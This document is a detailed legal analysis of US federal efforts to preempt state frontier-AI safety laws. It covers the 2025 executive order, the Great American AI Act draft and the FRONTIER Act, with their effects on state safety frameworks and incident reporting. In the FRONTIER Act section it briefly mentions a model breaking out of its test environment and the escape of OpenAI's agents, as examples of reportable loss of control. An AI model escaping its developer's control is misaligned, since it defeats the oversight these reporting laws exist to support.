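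Section 3 of the executive order directed the Attorney General to form a litigation task force solely to challenge state AI laws. A memo of 9 January 2026 established it, S&P Global reported. The first case to follow began on 9 April, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. The department's own complaint alleged that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg. This constitutional claim does not depend on any federal AI policy. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

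Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the disputed rules by July. The lawsuit may have hurried the repeal, but Governor Jared Polis had long wanted to be rid of the law, though he had signed it. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws.

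Section 4 of the executive order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that force models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include state laws that impose duties A and B. Supporters of a federal reporting statute would have trouble making this First Amendment argument, because the amendment binds Congress too. The department had not released the list by late April and does not appear to have done so since.

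Under Section 5, the Commerce Department had to deny listed states, as far as federal law allowed, their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that these funds total more than $21 billion nationally. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.

It is unclear whether the BEAD condition would survive in court. Congress set a formula for distributing the money and did not mention AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a comparable attempt to tie transportation grants to immigration enforcement. But under the BEAD statute, courts may overturn funding decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, so states would have a harder case. Under the order's terms, no state could lose BEAD money without a published list.

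The funding threat can work without a lawsuit, though it probably works least well in the states that matter most for frontier AI. Bullock cites the view that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to forgo it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also describes direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

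Section 6 of the executive order bears most directly on reporting. It directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and other communications networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. FedScoop reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency would do so and was "open-minded on where that goes". The 90-day deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list, so the delay to that list left the FCC without a fixed deadline. The agency does not appear to have proposed a standard.

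Section 7 of the executive order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC published a proposed statement in July 2026, almost four months late, and took comments until 31 July (Arnold & Porter, 2026). It does not appear to have issued a final version. Even if federal law does preempt such state laws, that would not affect duties A to C, because a developer can file a report without changing its model's outputs.

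Under Section 8 of the executive order, two White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill could not preempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of data-center infrastructure, or the states' own use of AI. A National AI Legislative Framework followed in March 2026.

States, including New York and Illinois, continued to legislate. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. In December, an industry association was still describing an expansion of state AI regulation (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

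### Why the order could not preempt state law

Federal statutes can displace state law, and so can regulations that an agency has properly adopted under a statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988). An executive order that rests on no such statute is only an instruction from the President to federal officials, so it cannot displace state law. Ropes & Gray (2026) therefore advised companies to keep obeying state AI laws until a court strikes them down.

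An agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the FCC override state rules on how telephone companies account for aging equipment. The Court held that the FCC could not preempt state law just because it believed its own rules would best serve federal policy. To displace duties A to C, an agency would need statutory authority over AI reporting and a binding regulation adopted under that authority. The regulation would have to conflict with the state duty or expressly displace it within the limits of the agency's power.

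The FCC lacks the authority to preempt state AI laws. Its main statute covers telecommunications services, and its express preemption power concerns state rules that prevent a company from offering them. A duty to publish a safety framework does not do that. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly favors preemption, concluded in *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws* that the agency was highly unlikely to succeed. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions made the same objection in an earlier FCC inquiry, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Courts have also become less willing to find large new powers in old statutes.

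The FTC has authority over deceptive practices, but a policy statement is not a binding regulation. States have also long enforced their own consumer laws alongside federal law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the agency that it could not preempt state AI laws "that Congress has not displaced".

A voluntary agreement, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, has even less effect on state law. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) A company that makes commitments to the President still has to meet its duties under California law. States could accept compliance with a federal document in place of compliance with their own rules, as their equivalence clauses allow in some cases, but they would be exercising state power.

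### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the moratorium and the order point to the national market for AI. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn’t understand state borders" and that Congress should set the rules for interstate commerce. According to the order, 50 sets of rules also burden start-ups most. These are good reasons for a federal standard but much weaker reasons to ban state laws without one. The frontier laws barely burden start-ups, since most of their duties apply only to large developers.

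Some supporters of preemption argue that the Constitution already forbids these state laws because they burden interstate commerce. This argument is unlikely to succeed because the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), mostly confined such challenges to laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders, and the frontier laws do not.

The national security argument for the moratorium is that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and state rules slow its companies down. A pause can also take effect long before Congress agrees on a full statute, and Reason counted nearly 1,000 state AI bills pending in mid-2025. These arguments deserve weight against state limits on development, but they are weak against state reporting requirements, because the national security officials who worry about stolen model weights have reason to want incident reports.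 The moratorium would have stopped states from collecting many of those reports without requiring companies to send them to the federal government instead.

Opponents doubt that Congress would ever have filled the gap. Blackburn listed the technology bills that Congress had failed to pass and told the Senate, "you know who has passed it? It is our states." A long pause could make the problem worse, because companies already free of state rules would have less reason to accept federal ones. In total, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state lawmakers signed a letter against the moratorium. State politicians can be expected to defend their own powers, but the even split suggests that the objection was not partisan. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) quotes Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican who shared the concern about overregulation but denied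 that Washington could stop him from protecting his constituents.

Democrats in Congress responded to the order with the GUARDRAILS Act, a 2026 bill to repeal it. Congress has not passed the bill. Repeal would end the order's instructions on lawsuits, grants and the FCC. The Justice Department could still join cases like the one in Colorado, since its general power to appear in court does not come from the order. The bill also could not stop a later Congress from preempting state law by statute.

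## The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* paired a ban on some state AI laws with federal reporting duties, which the 2025 moratorium lacked. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, inviting comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte had backed the moratorium, but by February he wanted preemption and federal rules "in the same piece of legislation", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of any AI model for three years, even where federal law set no rule of its own.

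In exchange, the draft offered much of what California, New York and Illinois already require. Large frontier developers would publish and follow a safety framework. Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Incidents would count even if they hurt no one, so a theft of model weights would qualify without any resulting injury, which is not the case under the state laws. Every six months, a federally licensed organization would audit each large developer, judging whether its framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to sue under the federal law.

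### What section 121 would have banned

Under section 121, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. "Establish" goes further than the moratorium's "enforce" because it also covers passing a law.

The ban applied to "any" AI model, which the draft defined as a set of weights that machine learning has calculated from training data. That definition includes a bank's small program for scoring loan applications. The federal duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state could therefore have lost the power to regulate how companies develop thousands of smaller models, and no federal duty would have replaced its rules.

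"Specifically regulating" is the hardest phrase to interpret. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute uses it. It is narrower than "relating to" but arguably broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal spam law. That phrase covers a state law only if the law's text names the subject that states may not regulate.

The draft defined "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment. The definition listed setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Deploying a model meant making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

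Section 121 saved three kinds of state law: laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, and laws that help a state use its powers under the act. Each of these provisions begins "Nothing in this section preempts", so it limits only section 121. A developer could still have argued that a state law obstructed the federal reporting sections, citing the draft's finding that model development requires "uniform Federal oversight". Under *Geier*, a savings clause does not necessarily defeat such an argument.

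### Which duties fall on which side of the line

Duty A, the published safety framework, is mostly about development, since section 121 expressly lists the decision whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Some parts of a framework cover later events, such as the response to an accident with a released model. A state could have tried to keep a shorter framework requirement limited to those parts.

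Duty B, incident reporting, covers incidents both during development and after deployment. If a released model escapes its developer's control, the incident happens after deployment, so the state can probably still demand a report. If thieves copy the weights of a model that is still in training, the state probably can no longer require one, although it could argue that having weights stolen is not an act of development.

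The draft was less clear about whether states could still ask about a company's internal use of a model. For the federal duties, it counted a model as deployed only once a third party could use it, but Section 121 had a separate definition that left out the words "third party". A company that lets its own engineers work with a new model has arguably made it available for use, so states might have kept that power. The sponsors may not have intended this, since the draft also created a federal channel for reports on internal use.

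Duty C covers both training runs and computing clusters. A register of training runs regulates only development, so the draft would have preempted it, and the draft contained no federal register to replace it. None of the three states has such a register, so in practice the draft would have stopped states from creating one. A register of clusters covers machines, and it would probably have survived if it applied to every large cluster, whatever its use.

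California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, also falls on the development side. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists it among the laws the draft would preempt. According to the FAQ, AB 2013 has no size threshold and so burdens start-ups and open-source developers, whereas the draft would concentrate transparency on frontier companies. That is a fair complaint about AB 2013, but the draft would have freed the largest developers from the duty too, because it did not require frontier companies to describe their training data. The closest provision was a documentation template with a field for the date at which the training data ends.

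| State duty | Likely result | Federal duty in its place |
|---|---|---|
| A. Publish a safety framework | Mostly ends | Framework, within a year of enactment |
| B. Report incidents with unreleased models | Probably ends | Report within 15 days |
| B. Report incidents with released models | Probably survives | Report within 15 days, alongside the state's |
| C. Register training runs | Ends | None |
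| C. Register computing clusters | Probably survives if it covers all uses | None |
| AB 2013. Summarize training data | Ends for model training | None |

### Would SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 have survived?

Accounts of the draft disagree about its effect on the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override a group of state measures that included Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the preemptive effect to be greatest on these three laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the draft, took the same view in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), which calls the three laws development-level "by necessity" because only developers hold the relevant information.

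The sponsors' wording probably caused some of the confusion. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three laws, and listed AB 2013 and part of a California watermarking law separately as laws it would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the bill itself draws no such distinction. "Federalization" appears in the title of section 121, but the section's operative rule is the ban. The draft does not turn any state law into federal law or accept compliance with one in place of the other. State attorneys general would have enforced the new federal sections, not their own states' frontier laws.

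Federalizing SB 53 therefore meant preempting its main provisions and enacting similar ones in federal law. The draft would have overridden the core of all three laws, including the frameworks and the Illinois audit of them. Some parts would probably have survived, such as incident reports on released models and the New York and Illinois disclosure statements, which mostly list names and owners. The transparency reports might or might not have survived, because developers publish them at release but they largely describe testing done before it.

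### What happens after three years

Section 121 would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The federal framework, reporting and audit duties would have expired on the same day, and so would CAISI's authority. The starting dates match less well. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, the timetable would have been:

- 1 January 2027: the ban begins, SB 53's framework duty stops and New York's does not start
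- 30 June 2027: CAISI's deadline for opening its incident-reporting system
- 1 January 2028: the deadline for large developers to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor
- 1 January 2030: the ban and the federal duties expire

For up to a year, no government could have required a safety framework. After that, the federal requirement would have been certain to apply for only two years.

When the ban expired, California could have enforced SB 53 again without a new vote. A state that had repealed its law in the meantime would have had to pass a new one, perhaps over the opposition of companies that had grown used to having no state rules. A state that wants to enforce its law after a ban should therefore avoid repealing it.

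The status of laws passed during the ban is less certain. Because section 121 forbids states to "establish" such laws, a developer could argue that a statute passed in 2028 was void from the start, even if it took effect only in 2030. The state would answer that a law not yet in effect regulates nobody, and that under *Murphy* Congress may not forbid a legislature to pass a law. The state's argument seems stronger, but a cautious legislature would pass the law again after the ban ended.

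According to Trahan's office, the sunset would force Congress to stay engaged. It gives both sides a reason to bargain, since developers would lose the ban and supporters of regulation would lose the federal audits. Expiry would hurt developers more, because the state laws would return. But each section had its own expiry clause, so Congress could have renewed the ban and let the federal duties lapse. A drafter can guard against this with one sentence: "Section 121 has effect only while sections 111 and 112 are in force." A later Congress could still remove the link, but would have to do so openly.

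### The case for one national standard

In an opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sponsors argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, so "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." They said a single standard would cover every American and give companies the clarity to invest, and that only a law written by both parties could survive changes of government. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that a patchwork of 50 state laws would put the country behind China.

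Trahan replied to the charge of stripping states of power by saying that the plan reshaped that power. The federal government would govern how companies build models, while states would govern how people use them and help enforce the federal rules. Her office said that having several enforcers meant the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

These are good arguments for a federal law, but most of them do not require a ceiling. A federal floor would protect people nationwide just as well, and state attorneys general could enforce it too. Only the argument about clarity is a reason to displace stricter state rules, and like the patchwork argument, it is stronger against future limits on training than against the existing frontier laws.

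### Bullock's critique

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He praised it mainly because the federal government can write detailed rules. He cited xAI's framework as an example of how little a company can publish and still comply with SB 53. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such documents. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, which rewards lenient auditors. The draft would have let CAISI license auditors and revoke their licenses.

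Bullock also found gaps in the draft's federal safeguards. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a company can create serious dangers legally. It also left unclear whether a developer had to fix the problems an auditor found. Trahan's office signaled that it was willing to address both points. Another weakness is that the draft made licensed auditors immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited, so the risk of losing their license would have been their main incentive to be honest.

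Bullock objected that courts applying the preemption clause would look at what a state law does, whatever its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly preempt Texas's AI law (TRAIGA) and Colorado's SB 189 on automated decisions, and might preempt child-safety laws such as Idaho's.

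*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that Bullock kept writing "AI development" where the draft had "AI model development". Most state laws regulate finished products, which companies usually build on models that others have trained. Idaho's law, for instance, applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public, and they can comply by adding age checks, filters and crisis protocols without changing the model's weights.

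The reply is persuasive about Idaho's law, and it shows that Bullock's list of threatened laws is probably too long. But it makes the clause look narrower than it was. The draft treated anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the result, and many ordinary companies fine-tune models. An employer that trains its own hiring model would also be a developer, so parts of a state law on hiring software could be preempted for that employer but still apply to a competitor that bought a finished product.

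Bullock's other point, that the draft would have blocked the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, matters more than the dispute over existing laws. For example, until the sunset, California could not have adopted the testing during training or the cap on recursive self-improvement proposed in its November 2026 recommendations. Bullock also feared that the 2026 framework would stay in place indefinitely, because states pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does. The sunset makes that less likely, but Congress could renew the ban.

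Bullock would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which the federal law displaces only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaces them with equivalent duties. This is the more sensible approach for a reporting statute, because states give up authority only over the subjects that federal law takes over.

### Other objections

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the line between development and deployment breaks down in practice. Companies that deploy a model often cannot change its weights or see its training data, so a state that may regulate only deployment cannot address the cause of a harm. Training records may also be the only evidence of why a model discriminated. The draft partly addressed this by preserving civil rights laws and common-law suits, in which a court can order a developer to hand over documents. But it would have barred states from requiring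 AI developers to create such records. The exception for laws of general applicability is also uncertain because, as Bullock has written elsewhere, experts agree very little about what the phrase means in AI bills.

Child safety was another complaint. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* noted that the draft did not mention protections for children, and a spokesperson for Obernolte replied that he wanted them in separate legislation. Under that approach, child-safety advocates would have had to accept preemption before getting the protections.

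More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The three Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI rejected the draft on the day of its release. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets.

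According to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), Trahan said on 9 June that she still hoped for action that year. The FRONTIER Act followed in July with a narrower preemption clause.

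## The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026

The FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's ban on state laws about model development. It would instead bar states from requiring outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925.

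The new clause comes close to the one-to-one preemption Bullock wanted in June, and he called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The clause still has two serious problems. It bans only "new" state obligations, which may leave existing state laws in force against the sponsors' wishes. It would also take effect at enactment, while most of the federal duties would start six months to two or more years later.

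### The federal duties

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also owes the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
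- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check that it does, file a disclosure statement and send quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must retain a federally licensed assessor to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

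A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates that about five companies fall in the top tier.

Like the June draft, the bill counts the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The Canary Institute reads "loss of control" to include a model breaking out of its test environment. Under that reading, the bill would cover the escape of OpenAI's agents, which California's law did not. The bill does not define the phrase, so a developer could dispute that reading.

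### What section 9 would ban

Section 9 defines three subjects on which states lose power:

- **Transparency:** a developer's disclosure, to anyone, of how it handles catastrophic risks or how its models performed in tests for them. Facts about a model's capabilities, training or deployment also count if the disclosure relates to such risks.
- **Auditing:** an assessment by anyone other than the developer of its work on catastrophic risks, or of its compliance with rules meant to reduce them.
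- **Incident reporting:** a developer's report to any government body of safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or of other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

On these subjects, no state or city may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. A developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless it only deploys one.

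State rules outside the three subjects face only the ordinary risk of conflict preemption, so the bill would displace the state rules that burden developers least and might leave heavier ones in place. Section 9 would bar the independent testing and wider incident reporting in California's November recommendations. It would not expressly bar the cap on recursive self-improvement or the shutdown power, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or a report. A developer could argue that a state shutdown order obstructs section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But section 8 is exclusive only against other federal officials.

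### Does "new" mean later or additional?

The bill does not define "new". If the word means "enacted after the federal act", then SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all survive, and states lose only the power to add to them. New York's office could probably no longer add reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois would have a harder case because its framework and audit duties first apply to companies on 1 January 2028. A developer could argue that an obligation starting in 2028 is new even though the statute dates from 2026.

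If "new" means additional to what the federal act requires, the clause works much like the "in addition to or different from" preemption clauses in older statutes. A state could keep a duty that copies the federal one, so much of the three states' framework duty would survive, because the state and federal lists of topics overlap heavily. The incident-reporting duty would raise the familiar dispute over whether having to file a second report with a second office is itself an additional requirement.

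Neither meaning gives the sponsors the result they want. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. To reach that result, a court would have to read "new" as covering any duty that a state creates specifically for AI developers, as opposed to duties they already owe under general law.

A developer's best textual argument is that the verb "enforce" suggests Congress meant to cover existing laws as well as future ones. The state can answer that "new" must have some meaning, and that in ordinary English a law in force since January 2026 does not impose new obligations in 2027. The bill's supporters describe the clause differently from one another. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that it preempts "new state rules", while the Canary Institute treats the three state laws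 as displaced. The sponsors' summary is not part of the bill, and judges who read preemption clauses as closely as the majority did in *Durnell* may give it little weight. California would have a real chance of keeping SB 53, but the outcome would be uncertain until an appeals court ruled.

Congress could settle the matter with one sentence. It could displace the three laws by writing, "Subsection (b) applies to State laws enacted before, on or after the date of enactment of this Act," or keep them by defining "new" as "first enacted after the date of enactment of this Act."

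The Act does not define "substantive" either. New York's equivalence clause requires a developer that follows a federal incident standard to send the state a copy of each report, which a developer would call an obligation even if New York considered it a clerical step.

Leaving the three laws in force would burden developers less than it might seem. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* points out that all three states already let a developer comply by following a qualifying federal rule. The bill's 72-hour deadline and broad definition of an incident would probably satisfy the incident-reporting tests in California and New York, if those states' offices chose to designate the bill as a qualifying rule.

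### Federal duties for frontier models, a state ban for any model

The federal duties apply only to frontier models, but section 9 refers to any "AI model". The mismatch does little harm for transparency and auditing, because both subjects depend on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. So a state could probably still demand a safety report on a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations.

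The incident-reporting subject has no such limit. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include the material failure of a safety mitigation. Suppose a state requires makers of diagnostic software to tell its health department when a faulty model misses cancers. The maker of a small diagnostic model would not have to report to the Commerce Department, yet it could argue that section 9 bars the state's requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of this kind of overreach in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, which mentions laws on AI safety for patients and consumers.

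The state could reasonably reply that the heading reads "Frontier AI incident reporting" and that most of the examples concern frontier risks. The next paragraph also covers "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm, which implies that the incidents already listed do too. A drafter could avoid the dispute by writing "a critical safety incident involving a frontier model".

The bill and California's SB 53 also set different size thresholds. A company with $600 million in revenue last year that spent $800 million on AI development over three years is a large developer under SB 53 but not under the bill. If section 9 displaces SB 53, no government can require that company to publish a framework. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and each increase would free more companies from the federal framework duty without returning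 them to state law. Adding one sentence to the bill would prevent this: "Subsection (b) applies to a developer only on subjects for which this Act imposes a duty on that developer."

### The four saved powers

Section 9 leaves states four powers: enforcing generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, regulating the use and deployment of AI systems, protecting minors, and setting rules for the AI that state governments buy or use.

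The states' power over general laws should preserve most negligence and fraud suits. Unlike the June draft, this bill does not name common-law remedies, but it exempts "other requirements" from preemption, a phrase that normally includes common-law duties.

The state's power over deployment comes with the condition that it not impose substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. Many companies both build a chatbot and offer it to the public, so their lawyers would test every chatbot law against this condition. A state law that fails the condition is invalid only if it also falls within one of the three banned subjects, and a rule on age checks does not.

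States' power to protect minors could produce arbitrary results if courts read the incident-reporting ban broadly. A state could require a report when an AI system injures a 17-year-old patient but perhaps not when it injures an 18-year-old.

The power over state purchasing may be the most useful one for states that want to keep duties A and B. California could refuse to buy AI from any developer that does not publish a framework and send incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, though this would work only on companies that want the state's business. The Supreme Court held a state purchasing law preempted in *Crosby*, but in that case Congress had not preserved such laws from preemption.

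SB 53's whistleblower section probably survives without any of these powers, because the banned subjects concern what a developer discloses or reports, not what its employees do. This matters because the bill contains no whistleblower protection of its own, an omission that ARI and the Canary Institute both criticized.

### The four example duties

The table shows the effect of the two ordinary meanings of "new". Under the sponsors' reading of the clause, duties A and B would end.

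| State duty | If "new" means enacted later | If "new" means beyond the federal act | Federal duty in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Publish a safety framework | Existing laws survive; states cannot add more | Survives where it matches the federal duty | Framework for large developers, after a year |
| B. Report incidents to a state office | Existing laws survive; states cannot add more | Open to challenge as a second filing | Report within 72 hours, once a federal channel opens |
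| C. Register training runs | Depends on the register's purpose | Depends on the register's purpose | None |
| C. Register computing clusters | Probably survives if it covers only machines | Probably survives if it covers only machines | None |
| D. Report electricity and water use | Survives | Survives | None |

A state register of training runs is hard to classify because whether section 9 applies depends on why the state keeps it. The transparency subject includes facts about a model's training only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. Section 9 therefore does not apply if a state energy office uses the register to forecast demand for power, but it probably does if an emergency office uses the same form to watch for dangerous models. A threshold of 10^26 operations would count against the state, since that number comes from the frontier safety laws.

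The auditing subject adds to the doubt because it includes any requirement to obtain "registration" or "other approval" in connection with training, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. A developer would cite that language against a state that made registration a condition of training. The state would answer that its office only files the form and makes no assessment. If the developer won, no government would hold a register of training runs, because the federal disclosure statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

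This bill would not preempt Duty D, which was at risk under the bare ceiling described earlier. A data center's water report concerns neither catastrophic risk nor an incident involving an AI model.

### The gap between the ban and the duties

Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would take effect when the bill became law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, the timetable would be:

| Date | What starts or falls due |
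|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Ban on state requirements; transparency reports with new models; 24-hour warnings to law enforcement about imminent danger |
| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for the federal channels for incident and internal-use reports, and for rules on frameworks and assessors |
| 1 January 2028 | Frameworks, compliance audits and disclosure statements |
| One year after the first suitable assessor gets a license | Very large developers must have retained an assessor |

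The bill sets no date for the first license. If the Under Secretary granted it on 1 January 2028, the assessment duty would apply to companies a year later, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

The gap matters most for incidents. Suppose thieves use a stolen frontier model to attack a hospital on Monday, 11 January 2027, and a patient is hurt. Under the state laws, the developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by that Thursday and to California by 26 January. If section 9 had displaced those laws, the developer would have nowhere to file a report, because the 72-hour duty works only through the federal channel, which might not open for another five months. The developer would have to call the police if the attack still endangered life, but could otherwise lawfully stay silent.

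Delays in setting up the office would lengthen the gap. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* fairly criticizes the bill for requiring the mandatory regulations and the reporting channels within 180 days while setting no particular process for the Secretary of Commerce to appoint the Under Secretary. The bill also appropriates no money. The framework duty would begin on its fixed date even if the regulations were late, but the incident duty cannot begin without a working reporting channel.

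ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the market for private assessors would take years to develop while preemption would be immediate. He is right about the dates, but the loss is smaller than his objection suggests because no state now requires an outside assessor to judge whether a framework is adequate. The Illinois audit checks only compliance, and in this example it would start on the same day in 2028 as the federal audit. The public would immediately lose the state frameworks and incident reports, and states would lose the chance to require stronger assessments while the federal ones were pending.

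The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready. A clause to that effect could read:

"Subsection (b) takes effect for each Covered Subject Area on the date when developers must first comply with the corresponding duties under section 4 or 5, and has effect only while those duties are in force."

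The first half closes the gap at the start. It would keep companies under state law a little longer, but they already comply with California's. Section 4 would also need to make clear that the incident duty takes effect only when the federal channel is open. The final words address the Canary Institute's concern that a court might strike down the federal transparency duties, perhaps on First Amendment grounds, and leave the ban standing. Congress has no reason to take that risk, even though the outcome is not certain. Courts ask whether the rest of a statute can sensibly operate alone, and a ban without federal duties would invite a challenge under *Murphy*.

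Another sentence should protect pending cases: "Subsection (b) does not affect the enforcement of State law against violations that occurred before it took effect." Without that sentence, a developer that violated SB 53 in December could argue in January that California may no longer "enforce" the law against it.

### How states would get the reports

Instead of having their own reporting systems, states would get access to the federal one if their attorneys general opt in. An attorney general who opts in under section 4 would receive incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use. A separate opt-in under section 5 would cover licensed assessors' reports and referrals of violations.

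The access is not guaranteed, because both opt-ins operate "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue, with no deadline. If the Under Secretary never issued them, he or she could say that states had no way to opt in, and states that have not opted in cannot enforce the act either. Congress could let states opt in without regulations: "A State attorney general may opt in by written notice to the Under Secretary, effective after 30 days whether or not regulations have issued."

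The bill also sets no deadline for passing reports on to states. A developer has 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department, which could then take weeks to tell California. The reports would go to the state's attorney general, whereas SB 53 sends them to an emergency office that can warn hospitals or utilities. It is unclear whether the attorney general could share a report with that office, particularly since the Under Secretary must restrict access to people with "a specific need to know".

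Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. If a state attorney general thinks a redaction in an assessor's report is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. The bill does not specify what happens if the redaction is improper, and it provides no such review for safety frameworks or transparency reports. It entitles the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General to the full assessment reports on request. That provision omits state attorneys general, although the opt-in seems to entitle them to the reports.

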